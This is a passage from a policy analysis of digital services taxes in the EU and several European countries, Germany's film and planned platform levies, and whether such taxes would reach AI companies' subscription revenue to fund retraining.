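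In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a budget of €1.98 trillion for 2028 to 2034, with five new sources of revenue that did not include a digital tax. *EU Shifts From Digital Tax to Broad Corporate and Sector Levies*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, attributes the omission to American tariff threats. The five sources would have raised around €58 billion a year in total, according to Global Redistribution Advocates' *Breaking the Own Resources Deadlock* (2026).

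One of them was a levy on large companies called the Corporate Resource for Europe (CORE), which the Commission expected to raise €6.8 billion a year. Brussels Report (2026), an outlet critical of EU taxes, writes that no member state reacted positively. CORE would also have been a poor substitute for a digital tax, because foreign companies selling online without a permanent establishment in the EU would not have had to pay it.

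The European Parliament brought the digital levy back in April 2026, when it passed a resolution with proposals to tax digital services, online gambling and crypto-assets (Euronews, 2026). Its members wanted about €60 billion a year in new revenue and offered the digital levy as an alternative if governments rejected other sources, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU long-term budget*. eucrim's *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget* (2026) notes that the budget draft Cyprus presented on 11 June, while it chaired the Council, did not mention Parliament's three proposals.

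Costa changed this in his budget plan, which the European Council's *Multiannual Financial Framework* (2026) dates to 21 November. He cut €204 billion from the Commission's budget and replaced the unpopular company levy with a digital one, as Euronews' *EU budget* (2026) explained. Companies would pay 3 percent of their net turnover from "online advertising, digital intermediation services and user-generated data", according to the draft quoted in Gulf News' *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget* (2026). The thresholds are again €750 million worldwide and €50 million in the EU.

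The rate, thresholds and taxed services closely follow the 2018 draft. The main difference is that revenue from the 2018 tax would have gone to the member states, whereas Costa wants the new revenue to go to the EU budget. Such a levy would not pay for Wildberger's retraining programmes directly, though it could reduce what Germany must contribute to the EU.

Estimates of the yield vary widely. Euronews' *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually* (2026) reported in September, before Costa published his plan, that a levy might raise up to €25 billion a year. EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026) cites an estimate by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which opposes the levy, of about €35 billion over seven years, or €5 billion a year. At a rate of 3 percent, €25 billion would require more than €830 billion of taxable revenue and €5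 billion about €167 billion, so the two estimates can hardly be for the same tax. Costa's document contains no separate estimate for the levy.

Publishers also object to the plan. The European Publishers Council's *MFF and the EU Digital Services Tax Must Not Penalise European Publishers* (2026) warns that the levy could apply to newspapers' online advertising, and that large platforms could pass their share on to publishers through higher fees. Only publishing groups above both thresholds would owe the levy, but smaller ones could still face the higher fees. The council also considers the 2018 model outdated, because newer EU laws target companies based on their market power and the risks they create, rather than on turnover alone.

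EU leaders discussed the plan on 26 November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said afterwards that the digital tax had gathered "broad support", as The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026) reported. Germany, which had slowed the project in 2018, no longer seems to be holding it back, according to Rudl's (2026) article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann*. But Germany leads a group of six countries that want a smaller budget and, as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU proposes tax on Big Tech, 200 billion euro cuts* noted, criticised Costa's draft.

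As in 2019, broad support is not enough to pass a digital tax. Sweden, another member of the group of six, expressed scepticism about new taxes in the week of Costa's proposal. Its Europe minister, Jessica Rosencrantz, said the money would only be "taken from somewhere else". On 2 December Ireland vowed to oppose the digital tax, which it regards as "self-defeating", according to Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026). Ireland chairs the Council until the end of the year.

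As of 4 December 2026 the levy is not law. Costa wants EU leaders to agree on the whole budget in December and the Council to take up the directive again in 2027. The directive would still need unanimity if it keeps its 2018 legal basis. The separate decision assigning the revenue to the EU would also need unanimity, as well as approval by national parliaments. But the budget talks give supporters a chance to bargain that they lacked in 2019, because a government that opposes the tax may want something else from the budget and can trade one for the other.

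### Paid chatbot subscriptions under the 2018 text

The 2018 draft would not have taxed an ordinary paid chatbot subscription, even from a company above both thresholds. In the earlier example, the German customer's €200 pays for the service itself, not for advertising or data about users. If the company used the customer's conversations to train its models, that would count as internal use, which the draft left untaxed.

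Only the platform category needs a closer look. A chatbot has users and an interface, but it falls outside the category because it connects each user with a model, not with other users. If the company added a feature letting subscribers share conversations or work together, the exemption for digital content would probably still apply. The Commission defined digital content to include texts, applications and "any other software", and the subscriber's main purpose would still be to use the software.

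The draft's definition of content excluded the data that makes up the digital interface itself, and the draft defined an interface as any software that users can access. A tax office could therefore argue that a chatbot is the interface and not content supplied through it. This would matter only if the chatbot also connected users with each other, because otherwise it would not be a taxable platform.

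The same reasoning applies to companies that pay for access to a model to build their own products. They buy computing and software, and the developer does not connect them with anyone. Since business customers provide most of Anthropic's revenue, the tax would not have covered most of its German revenue.

An AI company could still have owed the tax on other income. Revenue from targeted advertising in a free chatbot would have fallen under the first category. Commissions on purchases from outside merchants through the chatbot could have fallen under the second, because the draft also counted businesses as users. Revenue from selling data about users' conversations would have fallen under the third.

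Only this income would have counted towards the €50 million threshold. A developer with €5 billion of subscription revenue and €40 million of advertising revenue in the EU would have paid nothing. With €60 million of advertising revenue, it would have paid €1.8 million, or less than 0.04 percent of its European revenue. Costa's draft covers the same three kinds of income, so unless the governments add to them in 2027, an EU digital levy would leave most AI revenue untaxed.

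## Digital services taxes in force in Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom

Several governments introduced their own digital services taxes without waiting for the EU or the OECD. France began taxing digital revenue in 2019, followed by Austria, Italy and the United Kingdom in 2020 and Spain in 2021. France, Italy and Spain stayed close to the Commission's 2018 draft, while Austria taxes only online advertising and the United Kingdom taxes three kinds of platform.

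The rates and thresholds below come mainly from two comparisons. *Le imposte sui servizi digitali in Italia e in Europa* is by OCPI, a research centre on Italian public finances. *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2026) is the impact assessment that Poland's digital ministry, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, wrote for its own tax.

| Country | Taxed services | Rate | Thresholds (worldwide / national) | Start | Recent annual yield |
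|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Online advertising | 5% | €750m / €25m | 2020 | about €137m (2025) |
| France | Platforms connecting users, targeted advertising, user data sold for advertising | 3% | €750m / €25m | 2019 | about €700m (2024) |
| Italy | Targeted advertising, platforms connecting users, user data | 3% | €750m / €5.5m until 2024, now no national threshold | 2020 | below official forecasts |
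| Spain | Targeted advertising, platforms connecting users, user data | 3% | €750m / €3m | 2021 | €375m (January to November 2024) |
| United Kingdom | Search engines, social media, online marketplaces | 2% | £500m / £25m | 2020 | £944m (2025–26) |

The worldwide revenue thresholds are similar in size, but France and the United Kingdom count only revenue from the taxed services, whereas Austria and Spain count the group's total revenue. An AI developer with €20 billion in subscription revenue and €500 million in advertising revenue would fall below the French threshold but far exceed the Austrian one. It would owe Austrian tax once its advertising sales in Austria reached €25 million.

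### Austria's tax on online advertising

German politicians cite Austria as a model, and its tax is the simplest of the five. It applies to payments for advertisements that users see online in Austria, such as banners and search ads. It does not cover marketplace commissions, sales of user data or subscriptions.

Austria's tax base is narrow because the tax grew out of an older one on advertising. Since 2000, newspapers, broadcasters and poster companies in Austria have owed 5 percent of their advertising revenue. According to WTS's *Digital (online) advertising tax* (2020), the law left out online advertising because it was too insignificant in 2000. After the EU failed to agree on a digital tax, Austria announced its own in 2019, also at 5 percent. The Austrian Finance Ministry's *Digital Tax Act 2020* also repeats the familiar argument about physical presence.

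The new tax closed only part of the gap. Internet advertising is still exempt from the older tax, and the Austrian Finance Ministry's *Tax revenues from digital tax increased* confirms that the digital tax applies only to companies above both thresholds. If a shop buys €10,000 of advertising in a printed newspaper, the newspaper owes €500 in tax. If the shop spends the same amount on a banner on the newspaper's website, no one owes tax as long as the publisher is below the thresholds. If it spends the money on search advertising from Google, Google owes €500.

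Germany could copy the Austrian law, but this reason for it would not apply there. Germany has no general advertising tax that does not cover online companies, and AI subscriptions do not compete with an offline product that bears a special tax.

The Austrian tax is fairly simple to collect. As in the Commission's draft, the company that sells the advertising owes the tax. It calculates the amount itself, pays monthly and files an annual return. The tax applies to what the company receives from its client, minus what it pays to other online advertising providers outside its group. This deduction limits the repeated taxation that Cole criticises. The company can use data such as IP addresses to determine which advertisements users saw in Austria.

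The University of Vienna thesis *Die österreichische und die französische Digitalsteuer im Lichte des EU-Primärrechts* notes that the thresholds leave only a handful of large online companies liable, most of them based abroad. According to the same thesis, Austrian law reserves €15 million of the revenue each year for the digital transformation of Austrian media companies, which is about 11 percent of the 2025 yield. The rest is available for general spending.

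medianet's *iab austria fordert breitere Debatte über Medien- und Standortpolitik* (2026) reports that the industry association iab austria wants more of the revenue from Austria's digital services tax spent on innovation, competitiveness and media literacy. The Austrian tax could give Wildberger a modest model for financing retraining, since a fixed sum goes to a related purpose and the treasury keeps most of the revenue.

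Austria's tax raised €96 million in 2022, €103 million in 2023 and about €100 million in 2024, according to the Polish ministry. The association iab austria puts the 2025 figure at €137 million. The increase may be smaller than it looks, since the 2024 and 2025 figures come from different bodies. At a rate of 5 percent, €137 million implies €2.74 billion of advertising. This is close to the association's estimate of about €2.7 billion for the Austrian revenue of the big international technology companies, though it may have calculated one number from the other. Germany has about nine times Austria's population, so the same tax there might raise some €1.2 billion a year, none of it from AI subscriptions.

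Extending Austria's digital services tax was for a time an option in the 2025 budget consolidation package (Hofer, 2026, *Austria's digital service tax*).

### The broader taxes in France, Italy and Spain

France taxes advertising based on users' data and platforms that connect users, but exempts streaming, messaging and payment services. The tax comes up regularly in budget debates because many deputies want a higher rate. One amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, proposed 5 percent. According to its text, the house had voted for this rate during the debate on the 2025 budget, though the increase never took effect. *Amendement N° CF123* (Mercier, Brun and colleagues, 2026), submitted for the Socialists in January 2026, proposed 6 percent and was rejected. Another proposal combined 6 percent with a worldwide threshold of €2 billion, which would have taxed the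 largest groups more and exempted those just above the present threshold.

All these amendments would change only the rate or the threshold. They would raise more from the same advertising and platform revenue without extending the tax to AI subscriptions.

Spain uses the Commission's three categories almost unchanged. It charges the tax on each transaction and collects it quarterly, which the Polish ministry thinks could add to companies' costs. The national threshold is only €3 million, so the tax also covers groups with a small Spanish business. A group with €4 million of taxable revenue in Spain owes €120,000, while it would owe nothing on the same revenue in France.

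Italy abolished its national threshold in 2025. A group above the worldwide threshold now owes 3 percent from its first euro of taxable revenue in Italy. Companies can no longer avoid the tax by staying just below the national threshold, but some may spend more on calculating the tax than they owe. A group with €100,000 of taxable revenue owes €3,000.

### The British tax and its rule for low margins

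The British tax applies to the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from users in the United Kingdom. Its rules on the threshold and low profits differ from those in the Commission's draft.

The first £25 million of British revenue is tax-free, so a group with £26 million owes 2 percent of £1 million, or £20,000. This allowance avoids the sudden jump in tax at the threshold in the Commission's draft.

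A group with a low margin can also choose another calculation. Instead of 2 percent of its revenue above the allowance, it pays 80 percent of its operating margin on that revenue. With *R* for the revenue above the allowance and *m* for the margin, the tax is the lower of

0.02 × *R* and 0.8 × *m* × *R*.

The standard and alternative charges are equal at a margin of 2.5 percent, and the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) says the alternative becomes worthwhile below that point. Under the alternative, a group with a margin of 1 percent pays 0.8 percent of its revenue, and one with a loss pays nothing. The tax therefore cannot take more than 80 percent of the profit on the taxed service.

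Under this rule, an AI developer would owe no tax for a year with a margin like Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026, when it made an operating loss. The rule removes the harshest effect of a revenue tax but also much of the reason for having one, because the state again has to wait for a profit and check the company's costs.

The British tax has been cheap to administer. Setting it up cost the tax authority £6.3 million, about £1.5 million less than planned, and its compliance teams found no avoidance or fraud. The UK government says this is because a company cannot reduce a revenue tax by inflating its costs. The small number of taxpayers surely helps too. Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026) reports 32 taxpayers in 2025–26, up from 28 the year before, so the average payment was almost £30 million.

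The government still describes the tax as temporary and promises to remove it once countries agree on an international solution, which could take a long time because Amount A has stalled.

### Poland's draft and the coverage of AI

Poland published a draft law, the *Ustawa o podatku rekompensującym od niektórych usług* (2026), on 31 July 2026. It would impose a 3 percent tax from 1 January 2027 on groups with more than €1 billion of worldwide revenue and more than 25 million złoty (about €6 million) of taxable revenue in Poland. The taxed services are again the Commission's three categories. Companies that mainly publish editorial material would be exempt, which would spare Polish newspapers the direct charge that European publishers fear from the EU levy.

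Poland's draft digital services tax would reduce a company's bill by the amount of its Polish corporation tax, certain research and development costs, and spending on fixed assets in Poland. EY's *Poland publishes draft legislation introducing digital services tax* (2026) points out that many other digital taxes have no credit this broad. A group with 1 billion złoty of taxable revenue would owe 30 million before these reductions. If it paid 10 million in corporation tax and spent 20 million on servers for a Polish data centre, its digital tax would fall to zero.

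So the draft rewards companies for investing in Poland, which comes close to Wildberger's wish for a domestic AI industry. But the state loses a złoty of tax for every złoty the companies would have invested anyway, and the large cloud companies build data centres in many countries without such an incentive.

The Polish ministry argues that its draft law will not become outdated as technologies such as AI develop, because it taxes types of service rather than types of platform. That is true of a chatbot's advertising, but an ordinary AI subscription would very probably remain untaxed. The draft taxes subscription fees for platforms that connect users, such as a social network without advertisements, but keeps the Commission's exemption for digital content, including software.

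Austria's digital services tax covers only advertising, and the French, Italian and Spanish taxes have no category for selling access to software. The British tax, which covers search engines, is less clear because a chatbot that searches the web performs some of the same functions. A tax inspector could argue that the provider's revenue from searches is taxable, but this would be a new reading of a law that Parliament passed before such products existed. It would also be hard to determine how much of a monthly subscription pays for searches.

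According to Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), 23 organisations wrote to the prime minister and the chancellor on 21 September 2026, asking them to extend the UK's digital services tax to AI companies. They argue that extending it to "the foreign AI industry" would capture some of AI's British revenue for citizens and workers. The proposal resembles Wildberger's and is just as brief. The letter doesn't define AI companies or specify which revenue would count.

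### Surcharges and who pays

Large companies have often announced that customers will pay for these taxes. Amazon raised commissions for its French sellers by 3 percent in October 2019 and for its British sellers by 2 percent in September 2020, so a commission of 15 percent of the sale price became 15.45 percent in France and 15.3 percent in the United Kingdom. In November 2020, Google began adding 5 percent to bills for advertisements shown in Austria and 2 percent for those shown in the United Kingdom. Apple kept its App Store prices unchanged and reduced what it paid app developers in France, Italy and the United Kingdom.

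Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, waited much longer. Since 1 July 2026 it has charged advertisers an extra 2 to 5 percent in countries with a digital tax, including 5 percent in Austria, according to *Meta-Gebühr verschärft Debatte im Werbemarkt* (Schmoller-Schmidbauer, 2026). An advertiser in Austria now pays €1,050 for a €1,000 campaign. If the surcharge is itself taxable, Meta owes €52.50 in tax and keeps €997.50, compared with €950 before the surcharge, so on paper it has recovered 95 percent of the original tax.

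Whether it recovers that much depends on how advertisers respond, and people in the Austrian industry disagree about this. Hannes Wurzwallner, the president of iab austria, expects advertisers to keep buying as before. Meta's platforms took in about €858 million in Austria in 2025, so he fears that more than €40 million extra will go to Meta at the expense of Austrian media. Andrea Swift, who runs the agency e-dialog, thinks most companies won't be able to raise their budgets and will pay the surcharge out of their existing ones.

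If Swift is right, Meta receives the same total as before and still owes the tax on it. The effect on advertisers then depends on the price of each advertisement. Meta sells advertising space by auction. If every advertiser has about 5 percent less to bid and the amount of space stays the same, prices before the surcharge should fall by about the same proportion. Advertisers would then get as many views for their money as before, and Meta would bear the whole tax despite the surcharge. If auction prices do not fall, the same budget buys about 5 percent fewer views, and advertisers bear the tax.

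An announced surcharge is therefore weak evidence of pass-through. To measure pass-through, an economist would have to compare how the full price per view changed after July 2026 in Austria and in a similar country where Meta added no surcharge. Even that would show only the effect of the surcharge, because the tax had existed for six years by then and Meta may have adjusted its prices earlier without showing it on invoices.

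The official assessments do not settle who pays the tax either. The UK government observed that some corporate groups had changed their prices to pass on part of the cost, but it did not estimate the share. It found some reassurance in the market's growth. The proportion of people using online marketplaces rose from 81 to 90 percent between 2019 and 2024, and spending on online advertising exceeded £35 billion in 2024. The government acknowledges in its review that this evidence is not conclusive. Market growth shows very little about who pays, because customers who cannot easily leave a platform will keep using it after a price increase.

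Poland's ministry is more confident, arguing that global companies with margins of up to 40 percent can absorb a 3 percent tax and that experience in France and Spain does not confirm a widespread shift of costs to smaller businesses. But a high margin shows only that a company could absorb the tax. Even a very profitable company has a reason to raise its prices if it would lose few customers by doing so. The ministry dated its assessment 31 July, a month after Meta's surcharge took effect in all countries with such a tax.

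Sellers set the price of AI subscriptions, whereas advertising is auctioned and advertisers can lower their bids in response to a surcharge. Announced surcharges may therefore be a better guide to the final price of AI than to that of advertising.

### Forecasts and receipts

Governments have often mispredicted the revenue from these taxes, in both directions. The United Kingdom expected £275 million for 2021–22 and received £380 million, almost 40 percent more. Officials had allowed for losses from companies avoiding the tax or misidentifying their revenue, but the UK government says these losses did not occur. Receipts then rose every year, to £808 million in 2024–25 and £944 million in 2025–26, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). The official forecast for 2030–31 is £1.4 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Services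 Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031* (2025).

Spain's 2021 budget forecast €968 million from its new digital services tax, but even in 2022 the tax raised only €278 million, 29 percent of that sum. Revenue grew to €303 million in 2023 and passed €375 million in the first eleven months of 2024. OCPI found that Italy's official forecasts had also been optimistic.

French forecasts were closer, perhaps because the tax was already several years old. The government planned for €756 million in 2024 and received about €700 million. For 2026 it expects €881 million, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale. The French tax authority's bulletin *Les recettes fiscales collectées au 1er semestre 2026* (DGFiP, 2026) shows receipts from the tax falling by 2.5 percent in the first half of the year. Payment dates can distort a half-year figure, but the 2026 forecast now looks ambitious.

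These receipts give a rough check on estimates for other countries. France accounts for about a sixth of the EU's economy, so a similar tax across the whole EU would have raised around €4.2 billion in 2024. That is close to the €5 billion a year that *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* gives for the levy Costa proposed in November, but far below the estimate of €25 billion. A German tax on the French model would have raised about €1 billion.

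Poland expects to raise 1.7 billion złoty (roughly €400 million) in the first year and 31.7 billion over ten years. The first-year figure is about what Spain collected in 2024 from an economy nearly twice as large. Fast growth in online advertising by 2027 could explain the difference, but the ministry does not mention the generous credits in describing its method, and these could remove much of the revenue. Where the ministry lacked data on a company's Polish sales, it estimated them from Poland's share of users. This probably overstates sales if advertisers pay more to reach users in richer countries.

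All these governments had difficulty with their forecasts because companies rarely publish their revenue by country and type of service. The same problem would affect a forecast for a German AI tax, which would also be uncertain because nobody has yet defined the taxable revenue and that revenue is growing very quickly, as Anthropic's quarterly figures show. An estimate based on last year's sales could soon be far too low, while one that assumed continued growth could be far too high if prices fell or the law exempted business customers.

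Such errors matter more when a government has promised the money to a particular programme. In the earlier example, where €100 million pays to retrain 5,000 people, a shortfall like Spain's would leave enough for about 1,400, and a surplus like Britain's would pay for 6,900. Austria avoids this risk by reserving a fixed €15 million for its media fund. The tax raised several times that amount in each year from 2022 to 2025.

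## Germany's film levy on streaming services and its planned platform levy

Unlike Austria, which finances its media fund from an ordinary tax, Germany pays for part of its film funding through a levy on companies that earn money from films. The proceeds go towards new films. Since 2025 the governing coalition has also been examining a levy on online platforms to support the media.

Under German law, people can be taxed without having any connection to what the money is spent on, but a special levy (*Sonderabgabe*) may fall only on a defined group that bears a particular responsibility for the task it finances. The film levy meets this condition. The platform levy could be either a tax or a special levy.

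### How the film levy works

The Filmförderungsanstalt (FFA), Germany's federal film board, has funded films since 1968. Cinemas, broadcasters and the video sector pay for this under the Film Support Act, whose current text is in the FFA's *FFG 2025*. A streaming service owes the levy if it earns more than €500,000 a year in Germany from cinema films. The rate is 1.8 percent if this revenue is €20 million or less and 2.5 percent if it is higher. The higher rate applies to the whole amount, so a service that earns €20 million every year owes €360,000 a year, and one that earns €21 million owes €525,000.

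The levy applies only to revenue from films that have had a paid cinema release in Germany or their country of origin. Series and films made solely for streaming are exempt, so a service that offers only its own series owes nothing, however much it earns. Because subscribers pay one price for everything, the law uses viewing time to work out how much of the subscription revenue counts. If a service earns €400 million a year after VAT from German subscribers, who spend a quarter of their viewing time on cinema films, the levy applies to €100 million and comes to €2.5 million, or about 0.6 percent of the subscription revenue.

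Politik & Kultur, a newspaper on cultural policy, reports that Netflix says its film levy is 2.5 percent of its revenue from cinema films. The levy must therefore be a smaller share of Netflix's total revenue in Germany.

The act applies to foreign companies without a German office if they offer a streaming service in German, but only to the revenue they earn in Germany. It exempts them if a film fund in their home country collects a comparable contribution on the same revenue. The levy therefore covers companies whose profits Germany often cannot tax because they have no permanent establishment there.

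The act also limits charging the levy twice on the same revenue. When one company sells its streaming service through another's platform, the second owes no levy on revenue for which the first has already paid it. An AI tax could use a similar rule.

Streaming services must report their revenue monthly, and the FFA can estimate it if they don't. The FFA can also estimate how much of a bundle's price is for films if the seller does not provide the breakdown. A service may settle up to 15 percent of its levy by giving advertising time to cinema films.

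### What the levy raises and pays for

The levy raised €53.3 million in 2025, according to the FFA's annual report, *GB 2025*. Cinemas paid €20.4 million, the video sector €19.9 million, and broadcasters and companies that sell television packages €13.0 million. Streaming services accounted for 90.6 percent of the video-sector revenue subject to the levy, or about €783 million. If they paid at the sector's average rate, they contributed roughly €18 million.

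These sums are small compared with the needs of the labour market. At €20,000 per person, the figure used earlier, €18 million would retrain 900 people. But the levy is cheap to collect. Of the 125 video companies registered with the board, 37 of them streaming services, more than three quarters owed nothing, so about 29 paid. The FFA's organisation chart lists one employee, under a team leader, for the video sector's levy.

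The board may spend up to 15 percent of its income on general tasks. After administrative costs, the law allocates 55 percent of the rest to film production, 25 percent to distribution and 20 percent to cinemas. The board can shift these shares somewhat, and money from broadcasters must go to production.

The streaming services therefore help pay for cinemas, which compete with them for viewers. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, objected to this kind of redistribution when the government renewed the levy in 2024. In its position paper (*Stellungnahme*), it argued that the law should strengthen the whole industry, including the companies that invest in content, and that five more years of the levy would burden those companies considerably. The payers do have some say in the FFA, whose 36-member administrative board includes people nominated by Bitkom and other internet associations,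 alongside representatives of cinemas, broadcasters and producers.

### How foreign services came to pay

Cinema operators challenged the levy before the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld it in January 2014. One issue was whether the federal parliament could pass such a law, since culture is mainly a matter for the states. The judges found that the law dealt chiefly with film as a tradable product and with the businesses that make and sell it, and that it could also pursue cultural aims. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) summarises the ruling in *Abgabe für Online-Plattformen* (2025).

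The German parliament voted in 2013 to extend the film levy to foreign streaming services. Because the levy finances state aid, the European Commission first had to approve the change, which it did in September 2016. Netflix sued to overturn the approval. In May 2018 the EU's General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible, without deciding whether the levy on foreign services was lawful. The video sector's payments then rose from €12.2 million in 2018 to €20.9 million in 2019. Much of this increase probably came from foreign services starting to pay, though back payments may have inflated it.

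The legal position of such charges improved later in 2018, when the EU revised its directive on audiovisual media. Member states may now require services that are based elsewhere in the EU but target the local audience to help finance European productions, provided the rules are proportionate and do not discriminate. The directive covers only audiovisual media, so a levy on AI services could not rely on it.

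The film levy also ends on 31 December 2029 unless parliament renews it again. The FFA must report by mid-2028 on how much the levy raises and how the industry is doing. For the last renewal, the federal government's draft act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über Maßnahmen zur Förderung des deutschen Films*, argued that film funding remained indispensable and that no other suitable source of money was available.

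A bill that the cabinet adopted in May 2026 would require larger streaming services to invest 8 percent of their annual net revenue in European productions, in addition to paying the film levy. The service in the example would have to invest €32 million a year, almost thirteen times its levy. The investment would not be a levy, because the company would choose its own projects and could earn money from them.

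The European Commission objected to the plan, according to Rudl's *EU-Kommission legt Weimer Steine in den Weg* (2026). EU law allows such obligations for the sake of cultural diversity, but the Commission suspected that Germany mainly wanted to strengthen its own production industry. It also found too little market data to justify the size of the obligation. The government had invited the suspicion by saying in its press release of 27 May that the companies would have to invest in Germany "as a film location" (Bundesregierung, 2026), whereas the bill refers to European works. The bill is now before the Bundestag, which will have to change it considerably.

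An AI levy could face the same objections if it charged mostly foreign companies for a domestic benefit and the government set the rate without showing what the programme would cost.

### Weimer's platform levy

The 2025 coalition agreement promised to examine a levy on "online platforms that use media content", with the proceeds going to Germany's media sector. In May 2025 Wolfram Weimer, the government's commissioner for culture and media, proposed a rate of 10 percent. He cited Austria's tax on online advertising as a model, although its rate is only 5 percent. He also offered to let the platforms pay voluntarily instead.

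A 10 percent platform levy with the Austrian tax base might raise about €2.4 billion a year in Germany if advertising sales did not fall. That is twice the earlier estimate for the Austrian rate and about 45 times the yield of the film levy. A platform with a 30 percent profit margin would lose a third of its profit on German advertising if it absorbed the platform levy, so it would have a strong reason to raise prices.

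The Greens sent the government 17 questions about the plan in the summer of 2025. They asked which businesses would pay, whether the charge would be a tax or a levy, how Weimer had arrived at 10 percent, and how the government would stop platforms from passing the cost on to advertisers.

The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2025) replied on 12 August that the work was at an early stage. It had not yet decided on a definition of "online platform", a rate, a tax base or a threshold, so it could not estimate the revenue. It was considering both a tax and a special levy. Talks with the industry had not produced an agreement on voluntary payments. Weimer's office wrote the reply on the government's behalf but did not endorse in it the 10 percent rate he had proposed publicly.

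Schleswig-Holstein was more specific about how to use the money. Its motion to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, called for a levy on online platforms. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, the proceeds would go into a special fund for local and regional media, broadcasters and publishers, so that people in every region could still get local news and programmes.

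This purpose is narrower than the coalition's, which could cover almost any media business in Germany. But Weimer wanted to define the payers broadly. He said that "media content" meant cultural works as well as journalism, so a music or video platform might have to pay even if it carried little news. Under Schleswig-Holstein's plan, such a platform would help fund local newspapers whose work it hardly uses.

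In July 2026 Weimer said the Bundesrat had already passed a resolution on the platform levy. Such a resolution is a non-binding request for the government to act.

### Where the plan stands

The Bundestag's finance committee discussed the planned platform levy on 24 June 2026, when it rejected a Green motion for a digital tax. The CDU/CSU group said the coalition would discuss the levy once Weimer presented his findings, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Finanzausschusses* (2026). In reply, the Left called the coalition's repeated references to the plan "pathetic" and said the government had announced the levy at the start of its term but had since produced neither a bill nor key points.

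The CDU/CSU also said it spoke of a levy rather than a tax because the money would have a fixed purpose. That does not distinguish the two in German law, since a tax can also have a fixed purpose, as the Bundestag's research service had pointed out nine months earlier. The distinction matters politically because the CDU/CSU rejects a digital tax and could otherwise end up agreeing to one under another name.

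The coalition's parties also disagree about whether to introduce the charge. Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, reported that Weimer and the SPD wanted a digital tax or levy but that the CSU, the CDU's Bavarian sister party, was blocking it.

A month after the committee meeting, Weimer told the newspaper Welt am Sonntag that he wanted to get the levy under way before the end of 2026 and thought it had a good chance in parliament, according to medianet's *Deutscher Kulturstaatssekretär Weimer fordert ein "TikTok Europa"* (2026). He argued that the large platforms "profit massively from journalistic content" and should help to finance the media.

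Little has happened in public since then. On 2 December a spokeswoman for Weimer said she could give no details of the levy's design because the government was still examining it and coordinating its position internally. *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann*, which quotes her, adds that Weimer's proposal is still only a vague announcement. He would need at least an agreed outline within the remaining four weeks of the year to claim that he had met his deadline.

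The digital levy that Costa proposed for the EU budget in November could apply to the same online advertising as Weimer's planned platform levy. Weimer's office says it will examine the EU proposals with an open mind. On €1 million of German advertising revenue, a platform would owe €30,000 to the EU and €100,000 under Weimer's original idea, unless the law credited one against the other. If Germany dropped its plan in favour of Costa's, the platforms' payments would go to the EU budget, and German media would have no claim to them.

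### Wildberger's idea compared with the two levies

Weimer's platform levy has had a place in the coalition agreement, a responsible minister and a foreign model since 2025, but there is still no bill. Wildberger's proposal has none of these advantages. It also differs from the platform levy and the film levy in who would pay and what the money would be used for.

| | Film levy | Platform levy | Wildberger's idea |
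|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Cinemas, broadcasters and video companies that earn money from films | Online platforms that use media content, still undefined | Companies with very high AI revenue, still undefined |
| What the money is for | Making, distributing and showing films | The media sector, or local and regional media in Schleswig-Holstein's version | Retraining and new work, whatever the industry |
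| How payers and purpose are linked | Payers sell films and need new ones | Platforms profit from journalism but compete with publishers for advertising | AI changes some jobs, but its sellers need not benefit from the retraining |

The film levy has the closest link between payment and purpose because its size depends on how much a company earns from cinema films, which the levy helps to finance. If German subscribers watch fewer of these films, the streaming service owes less. The service can also later license films the levy supports, even if it objects to the share of the money that goes to cinemas.

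The platform levy would lose some of this precision if Germany adopted the Austrian tax base. A video platform full of news clips and one full of cooking videos would owe the same amount on the same advertising revenue. The government could make the levy more like the film levy by measuring how much journalism each platform uses, but this would be harder than counting viewing time. For example, a search engine may show two lines of an article, and it is unclear how much of the page's advertising revenue comes from them.

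The coalition's wording might cover some AI companies. A chatbot that answers questions by summarising newspaper articles uses media content, and readers satisfied with the summary may never visit the newspaper's website. Whether the chatbot counts as an "online platform" depends on a definition the government has not yet written. If it did, the link would be fairly strong, because the developer would be paying for journalism its product relies on. But the coalition agreement requires the proceeds to go to the media, so none would be available for retraining.

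The link is much weaker for Wildberger's purpose. A developer might sell the same model to a hospital that uses it to shorten waiting times and to an insurer that uses it to cut staff. Both payments would count as AI revenue, although only the insurer's employees would need new jobs. The insurer also decides whether to dismiss them or train them for other work, and keeps the savings on wages. Other workers need retraining because their factory moved abroad or demand for its products fell, and it is hard to see why AI developers should pay for that.

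The developers would not clearly benefit either. If a former office clerk moves into a skilled trade, as Wildberger suggests, and becomes an electrician, households and building companies benefit, but the company that sold the AI hardly does. Courses in using AI at work would be closer to the film levy, since they could create customers for the companies paying for them, but they would do less for people whose occupations disappear.

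Employers and employees in Germany already pay for much of the country's retraining through their unemployment insurance contributions. The insurance covers most occupations, and its support for retraining does not depend on why a person needs it. To justify a levy, Wildberger would have to explain why AI companies have a special responsibility for retraining that this much larger group of contributors does not share. This would be easier if the levy only funded retraining for workers who demonstrably lost their jobs to AI, but someone would then have to establish the cause of each dismissal.

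A tax would avoid the problem because it doesn't require the payers to have a special responsibility. The Greens similarly said in the finance committee that a levy on platforms would be much harder to introduce than the digital tax they had proposed.

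## German attempts to tax digital companies, from 2019 to the 2026 Bundestag motion

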